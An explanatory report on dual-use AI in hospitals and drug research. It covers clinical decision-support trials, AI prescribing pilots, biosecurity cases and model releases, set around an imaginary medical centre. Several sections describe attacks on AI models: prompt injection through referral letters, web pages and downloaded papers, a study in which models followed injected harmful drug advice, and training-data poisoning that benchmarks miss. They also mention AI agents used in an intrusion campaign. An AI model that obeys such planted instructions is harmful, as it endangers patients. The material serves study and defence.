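# Dual-Use AI Risks and Governance in Healthcare and Biomedical Organisations

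## What dual use means for a hospital or a drug company

A capability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term began in export control, where it described goods with both civilian and military uses, and biologists later applied it to research that could help or harm. Hospitals and drug companies now encounter dual use in the AI models they buy. A general-purpose model can reason about a patient, plan a laboratory experiment and find flaws in software. A criminal may want help with the last two as much as a scientist or network administrator does.

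In the life sciences, "dual use" describes a piece of work, such as a study, a method or a modified organism. In a much-discussed case from 2001, Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive vaccine for mice added one gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the altered virus killed even many vaccinated animals. Their purpose was pest control, but anyone who read the paper learned something about defeating a pox vaccine. US policy later labelled the most worrying work of this kind "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The qualifier "of concern" is necessary because nearly all microbiology has some conceivable harmful use, and a review committee needs a shorter list.

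In AI, "dual use" describes a skill and, by extension, each request that uses it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, so one product has many dual-use skills. When it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the American developer Anthropic described much advanced AI use as dual use because queries that help a biology researcher or a security professional could be dangerous when they come from a malicious actor. The UK AI Security Institute also uses the phrase in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a government test report, for hacking skills that threaten networks and can improve their defence.

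A committee can read the protocol of an experiment and question the person in charge. A request to a model may be only one sentence long, and two people can type the same sentence for opposite reasons, so the wording is often not enough to judge whether an answer is safe. The judgment also depends on who is asking and on uplift, the developers' term for how much more a person can accomplish with a model than with other available tools. A fact from any virology textbook gives almost no uplift, even to someone who intends harm. Because of both considerations, developers now filter biology and security requests and offer fuller access to vetted customers.

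### Tarnbrook, an imaginary medical centre

Tarnbrook is an imaginary academic medical centre with clinics, a virology laboratory and a small security team. The laboratory modifies harmless viruses to carry gene therapies and also studies respiratory infections. The security team looks after the network, the patient portal and many connected devices, some of them old. One AI contract covers all three groups, and the chief information officer signed it mainly with the clinics in mind.

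A kidney specialist asks the model whether a patient needs a lower dose of an antiviral drug. A virologist asks which changes to a virus's outer shell would still let the shell assemble. A security analyst pastes in code from a scheduling program and asks whether a stranger could break in through it. All three are doing their jobs at Tarnbrook, but a weapon-maker or a hacker might also ask the virologist's and the analyst's questions. Their experience of the product will differ from the doctor's and change from month to month. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology. That change would have made much of Tarnbrook's biology work easier but made little difference to its virologists.

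### Misuse, error and attack

People use "dual-use risk" loosely for almost anything that can go wrong with a powerful model. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. They class cyberattacks as malicious use, along with biological and chemical weapons. This division suits a government, but a hospital needs a slightly different one because somebody may misuse a model that the hospital provides, or somebody elsewhere may use a model to attack the hospital.

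Misuse means getting a model to help with something harmful. At Tarnbrook, a laboratory technician with a valid login might ask how to make a respiratory virus spread more easily. A good answer would draw on the same knowledge of viruses that makes the model valuable to the gene-therapy group, and the model would not have malfunctioned. This is dual use in the strict sense.

Error is different from dual use. Suppose the model recommends the full antiviral dose for a patient whose kidneys cannot clear it, and a hurried doctor signs the order. The model has failed at its intended task, and nobody wanted the harm or has a use for the wrong dose. The distinction matters when the model improves, because a better model should make fewer dosing mistakes but give more help to the technician with bad intentions. A hospital has to deal with both problems at once. Bengio and colleagues describe current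 capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones, so the same model can be capable of assisting a weapon-maker and still misread a chart.

Only some attacks on an organisation involve dual use. An outsider who uses a model to find a vulnerability in Tarnbrook's patient portal relies on a dual-use skill in the strict sense, since Tarnbrook's own analysts want the same skill in order to fix it. But the attacker's account isn't Tarnbrook's, and the model may be another company's product, so no setting in Tarnbrook's contract affects it. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, in order to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, a line in a referral letter might direct Tarnbrook's software to forward the patient's file. This exploits a defect rather than a dual-use skill,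 because no honest user benefits when a model follows instructions from a stranger's letter.

The same event can be misuse for one party and an attack for another. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents (models that act through software tools, often over many steps, as well as answering questions) to infiltrate roughly 30 targets worldwide. The agents carried out most of the tactical work themselves, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its…*. Anthropic faced misuse by a customer, which a developer can look for in its own traffic, while each target faced an intrusion and had to rely on its ordinary defences.

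### Why one model raises all three

Much of the work in medicine, virology and network security consists of reading technical material, planning a long series of steps, and writing or running code. A model that improves at these tasks therefore improves at work in several professions at once, even though each has its own training and journals.

Two tests of closely related models show how drug-design and hacking skills overlap. In Anthropic's drug-design study, Mythos 5 (the same model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted) worked with protein-design tools and no human help. It chose where on a target protein a drug should bind, selected and ran the tools, and recovered when a step failed. For nine of 14 targets, it produced strong candidates, which the company is still investigating. The AI Security Institute tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a simulated attack on a corporate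 network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Although the subject matter is unrelated, both tasks follow the same procedure: survey the target, pick a weak or useful spot, run a tool, read the output, and try something else. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not establish that the model could break into a well-defended hospital.

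Programming is the most obvious link between general AI ability and biology, because a model can answer biological questions by writing software. In a genomics project that lasted more than a week, Anthropic's Mythos 5 worked largely by itself. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine-learning model to match cells that do the same job in distantly related species. OpenAI likewise tested its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, inside Codex, a product for programmers. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the model's predictions about unpublished RNA sequences with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile, though choosing the best of ten makes a high ranking more likely.

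Anthropic reports two cases in which models gained a skill without being trained specifically for it, which strengthens the evidence from overlap in method. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that performs well across the board and is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic had not trained it specifically for those tasks and attributed the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The second case comes from gene therapy, where adeno-associated viruses carry therapeutic genes into cells. Designers need to know whether a given genetic change will stop the virus's shell from assembling. Anthropic tested its models on unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. The Mythos-class models used biological reasoning alone, with no explicit training on the task, and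 beat protein language models, which are specialised for protein work. Anthropic noted that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, but it also called shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is still some way from designing a working pathogen.

Specialised training evidently still helps. If skills carried over completely, OpenAI would have had no reason to build GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, or to train GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, directly to identify software vulnerabilities. How much it helps is less clear. On LABBench2, a set of laboratory research tasks, GPT-Rosalind outperformed OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks and had no advantage on the other five. OpenAI then went back to its general models for the next improvement. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes an update that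 combines the coding and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5 with stronger medicinal chemistry and genomics.

The evidence for a link to bedside medicine is weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers healthcare, life-science and hacking tests of one underlying model, but a company that had trained hard for each field would also get good results in all three. The document does establish that the two products share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is the general version, open to everyone under strict safeguards, and Mythos is the restricted version, which vetted users get with looser ones. When Tarnbrook buys Fable for its clinics, it therefore also gets a model with virology and hacking skills, though safeguards restrict access to them.

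### How the models enter an organisation

Few hospitals acquire such a model through one deliberate decision. Staff often start with a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude, sometimes on private accounts before any contract exists. Programmers can use the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another, and can build them into tools whose users never see the developer's name. The big cloud companies also resell access. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* lists Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as channels for Fable 5, and most sizeable hospitals already rent computing from at least one of them.

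In 2023 Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records, began offering doctors draft replies to patients' messages, written by OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. A Tarnbrook doctor who uses such a feature may be using a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable at the time) without having chosen it or knowing which one it is.

Drug companies also encounter dual-use AI through research software. OpenAI names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the organisations it works with on GPT-Rosalind, which approved customers can use in ChatGPT, in Codex or through the API. A free Codex add-on connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 biological databases and tools, so a laboratory without approval can still use some of the tooling. OpenAI's *Rosalind* advertises a workbench in which a scientist supplies sequencing files, approves an analysis plan,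 follows the run and inspects the quality measures before choosing the next question.

That approval step is there because an agent with permission to change records or run laboratory software can do damage before anyone has read its output, whereas a bad answer in a chat window does nothing until someone believes it. Customers can also use a restricted model indirectly, through a security tool. Anthropic offers every customer on its Enterprise plan Claude Security, a product that uses the restricted Mythos 5.1 to scan the customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Tarnbrook's analysts could therefore use Mythos 5.1 to check their own code while Anthropic still denied them direct access.

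### The releases of 2026

Between April and November 2026 Anthropic released four generations of Mythos-class models, nine to twelve weeks apart. Had a Tarnbrook committee opened a six-month review of Fable 5 on launch day, it would still have been at work when the second successor arrived. The main dates are these:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. It had found thousands of zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists yet. Nolan lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the companies that received it for defensive work, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. None of the companies she names is a hospital or a drug maker.
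- 16 April: OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. On 11 September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small vetted group. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.
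- 12 June: Anthropic disabled both models for all users. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar their supply to any foreign national, a ban that Fortune (2026) reported as covering even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.
- 30 June: Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and global access to Fable 5 resumed, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day.
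- 1 September: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) puts the saving over Fable 5 at about 25% for typical work.
- 9 November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for the restricted version, and gives a price one fifth below that of Fable 5 in June for each unit of text.

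## Clinical reasoning: benefit, error and manipulation

The clinics are Tarnbrook's least controversial users of AI, because a question about an antiviral dose rarely looks dangerous to a developer. But their mistakes also reach patients soonest. Language models now score near the maximum on standard tests of medical knowledge, but those tests don't measure whether doctors treat patients better with a model than without one. Researchers have run trials on that question since 2025, and the results are encouraging for the quality of decisions but much less certain for patients' health.

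### From the record to the order

Suppose the kidney specialist's patient has shingles and failing kidneys. At the usual dose, the antiviral drug could build up in the blood and cause confusion or seizures. When the specialist asks the model for advice, the software first gathers material from the patient's record, such as the drug list, recent blood results and notes. This step can already introduce harm, because a kidney test may be a month old, a colleague may have copied an outdated drug list from an earlier visit, or the software may leave out the note that matters when it passes on only part of a long record. Some clinical products also search guidelines and journals and add what they find to the request, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). That search can bring in an outdated or hostile page.

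The model then writes its suggestion, which can recommend something harmful (an error of commission) or leave out something necessary (an error of omission). Recommending the full antiviral dose would be an error of commission. Recommending the correct, lower dose without advising a repeat kidney test would be an error of omission, which the specialist is less likely to notice because everything in the answer is true.

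The clinician then decides whether to follow the AI's suggestion. She may accept a bad one because the last fifty were good, which psychologists call automation bias, or dismiss a good one because the software interrupts her all day. Her order goes to a pharmacist, who will probably catch a wrong dose but has no particular reason to look for a missing test. Once the order is in the record, the next clinician will treat it as fact, and so will the next model or any AI agent that can enter orders.

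### Evidence of benefit

The largest body of evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that runs in the background of the electronic record. When an officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the drug list, the software sends the text to the model and displays a green, yellow or red response. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but does not have to change the decision. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed one officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's chest and credited the tool with helping her catch it. She said she would have sent the child home on any other day, but a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

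*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) examined 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. Outside physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error every 14 visits.

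Those figures need caution. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. They also judged the visit from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Patients reported little difference. At the follow-up call, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a gap that chance could easily explain. The median visit was more than three minutes longer in the AI group.

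The study also suggests that management affects whether clinicians act on the tool's alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians who could not see them, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%. Without changing the model, Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how their response to alerts compared with that of their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without access.

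*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After that adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one.

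The officers' decisions did improve. When reviewers assessed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group, as were the odds for the treatment plan. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents. There may have been little room for better decisions to improve patients' health, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. They also point out that newer models will probably reason better than GPT-4o.

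*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on a newer model, from a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians added to the paper in 2026. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below those of the leading models working alone. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and many left out sound recommendations it had given them. If they had adopted all its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's own. The study used written cases, so it did not measure what happened to patients.

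### Harmful and missing advice

Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM to measure how often a model's advice could injure someone who followed it. They began with 100 consultations that primary care doctors had sent in writing to specialists at Stanford. They altered details to protect the patients' identities and made ten variants of each consultation. For every case, physicians rated many possible actions as beneficial or harmful, and also rated the harm of leaving an action out. An error counted as severe only if all three raters gave it the most serious rating.

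The 2026 results cover 20 recent language models and four clinical RAG tools. These products made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and the four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a doctor who checks only whether each recommendation is correct will miss most of them. Every model performed worse when a case was changed in ways that should not have affected the advice.

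In one published example, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose, calling her oncologist and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, proposed giving the drug again, more slowly and with preventive medication. Both answers look professional. The tests ended in June 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the figures may overstate the error rate of the newest models.

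These figures describe what could happen if a doctor treated the model's answer as a complete plan, and do not mean that up to a quarter of patients would come to harm. The automatic grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up that a doctor might arrange without prompting. The more than eightfold difference between products is probably the most useful result for a buyer, and is a good reason for a hospital to test a product on its own cases before using it.

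Patients who consult a chatbot directly have no doctor to supply missing information. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Even a good answer may not help the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

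The models on their own identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and they chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. Participants often left out details the model needed, and some did not pick out the correct suggestion when it appeared. All three models date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions might narrow the gap, but a high score on a medical exam would not be evidence that it had.

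### Overreliance, neglect and lost skill

Qazi and colleagues measured automation bias in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, to see either sound model advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% among doctors given sound advice and 73% among those given the flawed advice. The training evidently did not reliably protect the doctors from being misled, although the sample was small.

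Penda's clinicians, by contrast, often failed to follow sound advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the randomised trial and considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these visits and disregarded it in nearly a quarter. The experts considered only 28% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified. A hospital that trains staff only to distrust the model could therefore lose much of the model's benefit.

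Doctors can also influence models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) covers 21 models that received a clinician's reasoning along with the case. When that reasoning was mistaken, the models diagnosed less accurately and repeated some of the harmful next steps it contained. A doctor who types in a wrong suspicion may therefore get it back as what looks like an independent second opinion. One remedy is to ask the model several times and keep only the steps that recur in most of its answers. In 10 of the 21 models, this would have removed every potentially fatal recommendation repeated from the clinician. A simpler precaution is for the doctor to ask the question before mentioning a theory.

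Skill loss takes longer to appear. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced image-recognition software, not a language model, to mark possible growths on the screen during an examination. The 19 doctors were experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared how the doctors performed in examinations done without the software before and after its introduction.

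Before the introduction of AI assistance, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 such examinations. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*. The six-point fall has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as the doctors' workload or their patients' underlying risk.

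There is also some evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results reassuring. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed roughly constant among those who could not, which suggests that clinicians learned from the alerts. Timing may explain the difference. Penda's officers commit to an assessment before the tool comments on it, whereas the colonoscopy software marks the screen while the doctor is still looking. If that is right, a hospital could protect skills by having doctors record their own view first. No trial has yet compared the two arrangements for language models over several years.

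### Manipulated medical advice

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an outsider can also cause them deliberately through prompt injection. A language model receives the doctor's question, the patient's record and any retrieved web pages as one body of text, and it cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read. It may therefore obey a sentence someone has written in a letter or on a web page, without that person breaking into the hospital's systems. For instance, a supplement seller might hide text on a health page, hoping that medical chatbots will recommend the product.

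In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three lightweight commercial models, and inserted hostile instructions. The models gave the attacker's recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations (94%). In the most dangerous scenarios, which included drugs known to harm unborn babies, they did so in 33 of 36. Most attempts in a small follow-up with larger models from the same year also succeeded. The 94% figure is not an estimate of the risk in an ordinary consultation, because the researchers directly controlled the inserted text, whereas a stranger's web page would first have to come up in a search. The result indicates that medical training material and general safety training had not taught these models to resist hostile instructions.

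False text can mislead a model even if it contains no command. An invented allergy in a referral letter might steer the model away from the best antibiotic, and its advice would be reasonable given the record. Hospitals can reduce the risk from both false text and embedded commands by restricting searches to sources they trust and showing the doctor which passage supports each recommendation. A pharmacist's independent check of the order also helps, because the pharmacist hasn't read the text that misled the model.

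Poisoned training data acts earlier than a malicious document in a patient's record, and its effects last longer. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which almost anyone can publish. If that text includes false medical claims, the model may absorb them into its weights and repeat them to every customer, with no suspicious document in any patient's record. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues trained small experimental models on deliberately corrupted data. Replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation was enough to make harmful answers more likely.

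The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks, so a buyer who relied on those scores would have missed the corruption. When the researchers checked the models' answers against a structured database of medical relationships, they caught about 92% of the harmful content. A hospital or its supplier could run a similar check without access to the training data, because the check works on the answers. Commercial models are far larger and go through additional training, so it is uncertain how much of the effect would persist in them.

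### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of decreasing supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample.

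The pilot depends on a 12-month waiver of certain state rules. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the system causes. Nolla may not sell patients' data, but it can give de-identified records to state-vetted outside auditors.

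The first stage can prevent harm, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. The later stages can only discover it. How much they discover depends on the numbers. If a certain error occurs with probability *p* and a reviewer always recognises it, the chance that it turns up at least once among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That gives the following chances for the two fully reviewed stages:

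| How often the error occurs | Seen within the first 100 patients | Seen within the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The stages are therefore long enough to expose a common fault but not to rule out a rare one. If 500 reviews revealed no serious errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as six in 1,000. If the weekly checks sampled 20 prescriptions, for example, it would take about seven weeks to have an even chance of finding a fault that affected one prescription in 200. If the model were replaced after the 500th patient, the new one would undergo only these weekly checks, unless the state required the stages to start again.

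Reviewers also won't recognise every error. Some acne treatments are unsuitable in pregnancy, and a reviewer who sees the same questionnaire as the AI cannot know about a pregnancy the patient didn't mention. A physician who sees the AI's choice before forming an opinion is open to automation bias, and side effects may appear weeks after the review. The staged design has no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether these patients do better than they would have with a doctor or with no treatment. It is sensible to accept these limitations for acne creams, because most mistakes will be mild and reversible, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for blood thinners.

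A review also needs a standard for moving to the next stage. For Legion, a company with another Utah pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physician agreement with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. These thresholds appear demanding compared with the results of an earlier pilot by Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own, though the state has started an independent review. Agreement is also an imperfect measure because the physician and the AI can make the same mistake.

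The Doctronic pilot also caused a dispute about who should judge the risk. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board objected that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who renew drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that Utah now sends clinical AI proposals to independent clinicians before approval and works with a group from the board.

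### When caution also harms patients

The argument against long reviews is that patients suffer while they wait. Wu and colleagues estimated that taking no action carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than for the advice of any model they tested. On those figures, a patient with no other source of care would be better off using even the worst model than doing nothing.

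Few patients face exactly that choice, because the usual alternative is a delayed appointment or a generalist with a reference book. The cases also came from doctors who already thought a specialist's opinion was necessary, so doing nothing was bound to score badly. The randomised part of the study is a fairer comparison, and physicians did better with AI there too. In Penda's larger trial, any benefit to patients' health was too small or too rare to establish.

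In the first Penda study, withholding AI advice may have contributed to a patient's death. To compare clinicians with and without AI Consult, Penda ran the tool silently for those without access. One of them saw a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, who later died. The clinician could not see the tool's several red alerts, which called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judged the death potentially preventable. An infant in the AI group also died after the tool had recommended oxygen, during a period when red alerts did not always appear on the clinician's screen. In that case, access to a good model would not have been enough without working software and a clinician who had learned to respond to the alerts.

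Two deaths are too few to show how much good a model does, but they are evidence against treating delay as the safe default. Developers face the same trade-off on a smaller scale when a filter blocks a doctor's legitimate question about a dangerous infection. The case for early access is strongest where specialists are scarce, the software only comments on a clinician's decision, and someone reads the safety reports every week. Tarnbrook has a kidney specialist on site, so its patients would lose less by waiting a few weeks for local testing than patients at a clinic where it takes months to see a specialist.

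## Biomedical research: when the skills for treatment also serve weapons

Wrong answers cause most of the harm in the clinics, but even a correct answer can be dangerous in Tarnbrook's virology laboratory, because treating disease and causing it require much of the same knowledge. For example, anyone who makes a live vaccine must first grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this example and that of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

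Both cases follow from how medicines work. A drug changes a process in the body, and researchers have to learn what drives that process in either direction before they can adjust it safely. Tarnbrook's gene-therapy group wants a virus shell that reaches the right cells before the immune system destroys it, and a natural virus needs the same ability in order to cause an infection.

The skills needed for treatment and for weapons overlap only partly. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that designing one working protein is much easier than building a viable organism. To cause mass harm, an organism would probably also need several other properties at once, such as efficient spread between people and resistance to treatment, a combination that most drug research never comes close to producing.

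### The Urbina experiment

The best-known demonstration of the overlap comes from chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company had software that proposed new molecules and avoided those it predicted would be toxic. As an experiment, they reversed this criterion so that the software proposed toxic molecules. In six hours it listed more than 40,000, according to Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025). The list included known poisons and new ones.

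The researchers made none of these molecules. Some of the predictions were probably wrong, and anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to find a way to manufacture the molecules. The experiment is important because the hazard came from the safety component, the toxicity predictor. A drug company needs a good toxicity predictor to protect patients, so it can't remove the danger by deleting it.

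Two Stanford chemists responded by publishing a call for action, and a wider Stanford group later drew up a framework for researchers. David Magnus, one of the group's leaders, said that scientists had been asking how to prevent misuse of their tools but "had no idea of what to do". Urbina and his colleagues were specialists running their own software, but general-purpose models and agents have since made such software usable for people with much less training.

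### General models, biological models and agents

A general-purpose model can summarise the literature on a protein, draft an experimental plan and suggest why cells in an experiment died. Much of this information is already on the internet, but Bengio and colleagues note that a novice can find it and put it in context faster with a model than with a search engine. Some models also give advice over live video or audio, which could convey a little tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally acquire by working in a lab.

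Biological AI models are trained on sequences or structures to produce designs and predictions. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Researchers used it and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed the design by experiment.

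A biological model works on sequences, so it cannot infer a user's intent or refuse a request as a chatbot can. Developers therefore try to limit what it learns. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later trained it on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to predict which variants of the Covid-19 virus escape immunity. Many of these models are also free to download. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading biological tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

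Data may be a firmer limit. In *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of well-organised data on pathogens currently makes it less likely that an AI tool could generate a catastrophic agent. The shortage will probably ease, because the same data would help to develop vaccines and detect outbreaks. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the most sensitive training data (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026).

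Running a biological model used to require someone who could install it, prepare the inputs and judge the outputs. AI agents can now do part of that work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how this lets more people use biological models and lets experts test many more designs than before. Agents can also direct equipment. In three laboratory tests, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA using scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Giving an agent this control also exposes the laboratory to prompt injection, since a hostile sentence in a downloaded paper might redirect the agent.

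### What drug researchers gain

Protein design offers the clearest measured benefit, because an outside laboratory can check each design. Many modern drugs work by attaching to a target in the body, and a small protein designed to do this is called a binder. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design binders for 15 targets. The company gave two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, a detailed prompt, publicly available design tools and one or two days of computing time. Staff approved access requests but gave no scientific guidance.

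Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. The typical hit rate in the field, meaning the share of designs that bind, is 10% to 15%. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% when it worked on all targets together and 35.1% when it took them one at a time. Mythos 5.1 then reached nearly 50% across 12 targets, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

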